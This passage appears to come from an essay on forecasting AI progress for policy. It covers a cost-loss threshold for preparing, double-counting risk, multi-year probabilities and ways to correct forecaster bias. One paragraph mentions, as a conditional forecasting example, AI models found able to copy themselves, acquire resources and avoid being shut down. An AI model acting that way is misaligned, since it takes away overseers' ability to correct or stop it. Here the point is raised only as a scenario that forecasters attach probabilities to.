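Tetlock and colleagues accept that society should prepare more for extreme events. But they argue that it can't prepare fully for every threat someone imagines, so it has to set priorities, and these depend on probabilities even if nobody states them. They ask what a prudent US president would have done differently in the fall of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

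A simple rule for such decisions is to prepare if

probability > cost of preparing / loss that preparing would avoid

Suppose a security programme costs $1 billion and would prevent $30 billion of damage if an AI milestone arrives. The programme is worth paying for if the probability of the milestone is above 3.3%, so the mixture forecast of 5.8% justifies it but the trend forecast of 2% does not. If the programme would prevent $100 billion of damage, the threshold is 1% and both forecasts justify it. If it would prevent only $5 billion, the threshold is 20% and neither forecast does.

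The official's threshold already accounts for the fact that a late reaction does more harm than a false alarm, so this is no reason to raise the forecast too. An official who raises 5.8% to 15% "to be safe" and then applies a threshold of 3.3% has counted the same concern twice. An inflated forecast would also mislead readers who face different losses. For example, a company deciding whether to drop a product because AI may soon replace it could lose more from a false alarm than from a late reaction.

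Long preparation times also change which forecast a government needs. If preparing takes four years, it needs the chance that the milestone arrives within four years, not one. If the chance is 5.8% each year and the years are independent, the four-year chance is about 21%. At 2% a year, it is about 8%. A government that compares a one-year forecast with the cost of a four-year programme will start too late, even if the forecast is perfect.

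### What each view recommends

Someone who thinks forecasters neglect sudden change should ask them to widen the tails of their distributions. The 80% intervals in the survey for 2025 were already about right on benchmarks, so the doubt is about the remaining 20% of the probability. Organisers could ask for the chance of a result worth two or more years of progress at the current rate, and for the chance of almost no progress, since a stall is also a sudden change.

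If forecasters' main fault is slow revision, they could commit in advance to how they will revise. In a project that Karger describes, people who disagreed about the risk of AI causing human extinction said how they would change their estimates if particular events happened by 2030. The sceptics gave a 1% chance that an independent body would find AI models able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If it did, they would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. Recording this commitment makes it hard to explain the event away later. It also lets forecasters check that their numbers are consistent, because today's forecast should equal the average of the possible later ones, weighted by their chances. To be consistent, the sceptics should lower their estimate to about 0.09% if no such finding comes.

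The view that forecasters misjudge speed supports plain trend extrapolation, in which a forecaster chooses a measure and a curve, writes down the forecast they imply, and departs from it only for a stated reason. Extrapolation is riskiest when growth is exponential, as it has been for METR's time horizons. Merrill and colleagues gave AI models 60 steps of a simulated epidemic in which infections were growing exponentially, then had a public-health intervention reverse the growth. The more capable models extended the growth more aggressively and made worse forecasts, but they did better when linear growth ended in the same kind of crash. A forecaster who extends an exponential trend should therefore also estimate the chance that growth falls below it, for example because companies run short of money or computing power.

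Those who think forecasters sometimes overestimate change and sometimes underestimate it would not correct all forecasts in the same way. They would track the accuracy of forecasts about capabilities, revenue and jobs separately, adjust a group only when its past forecasts show a bias, and stop adjusting once new results no longer support it.
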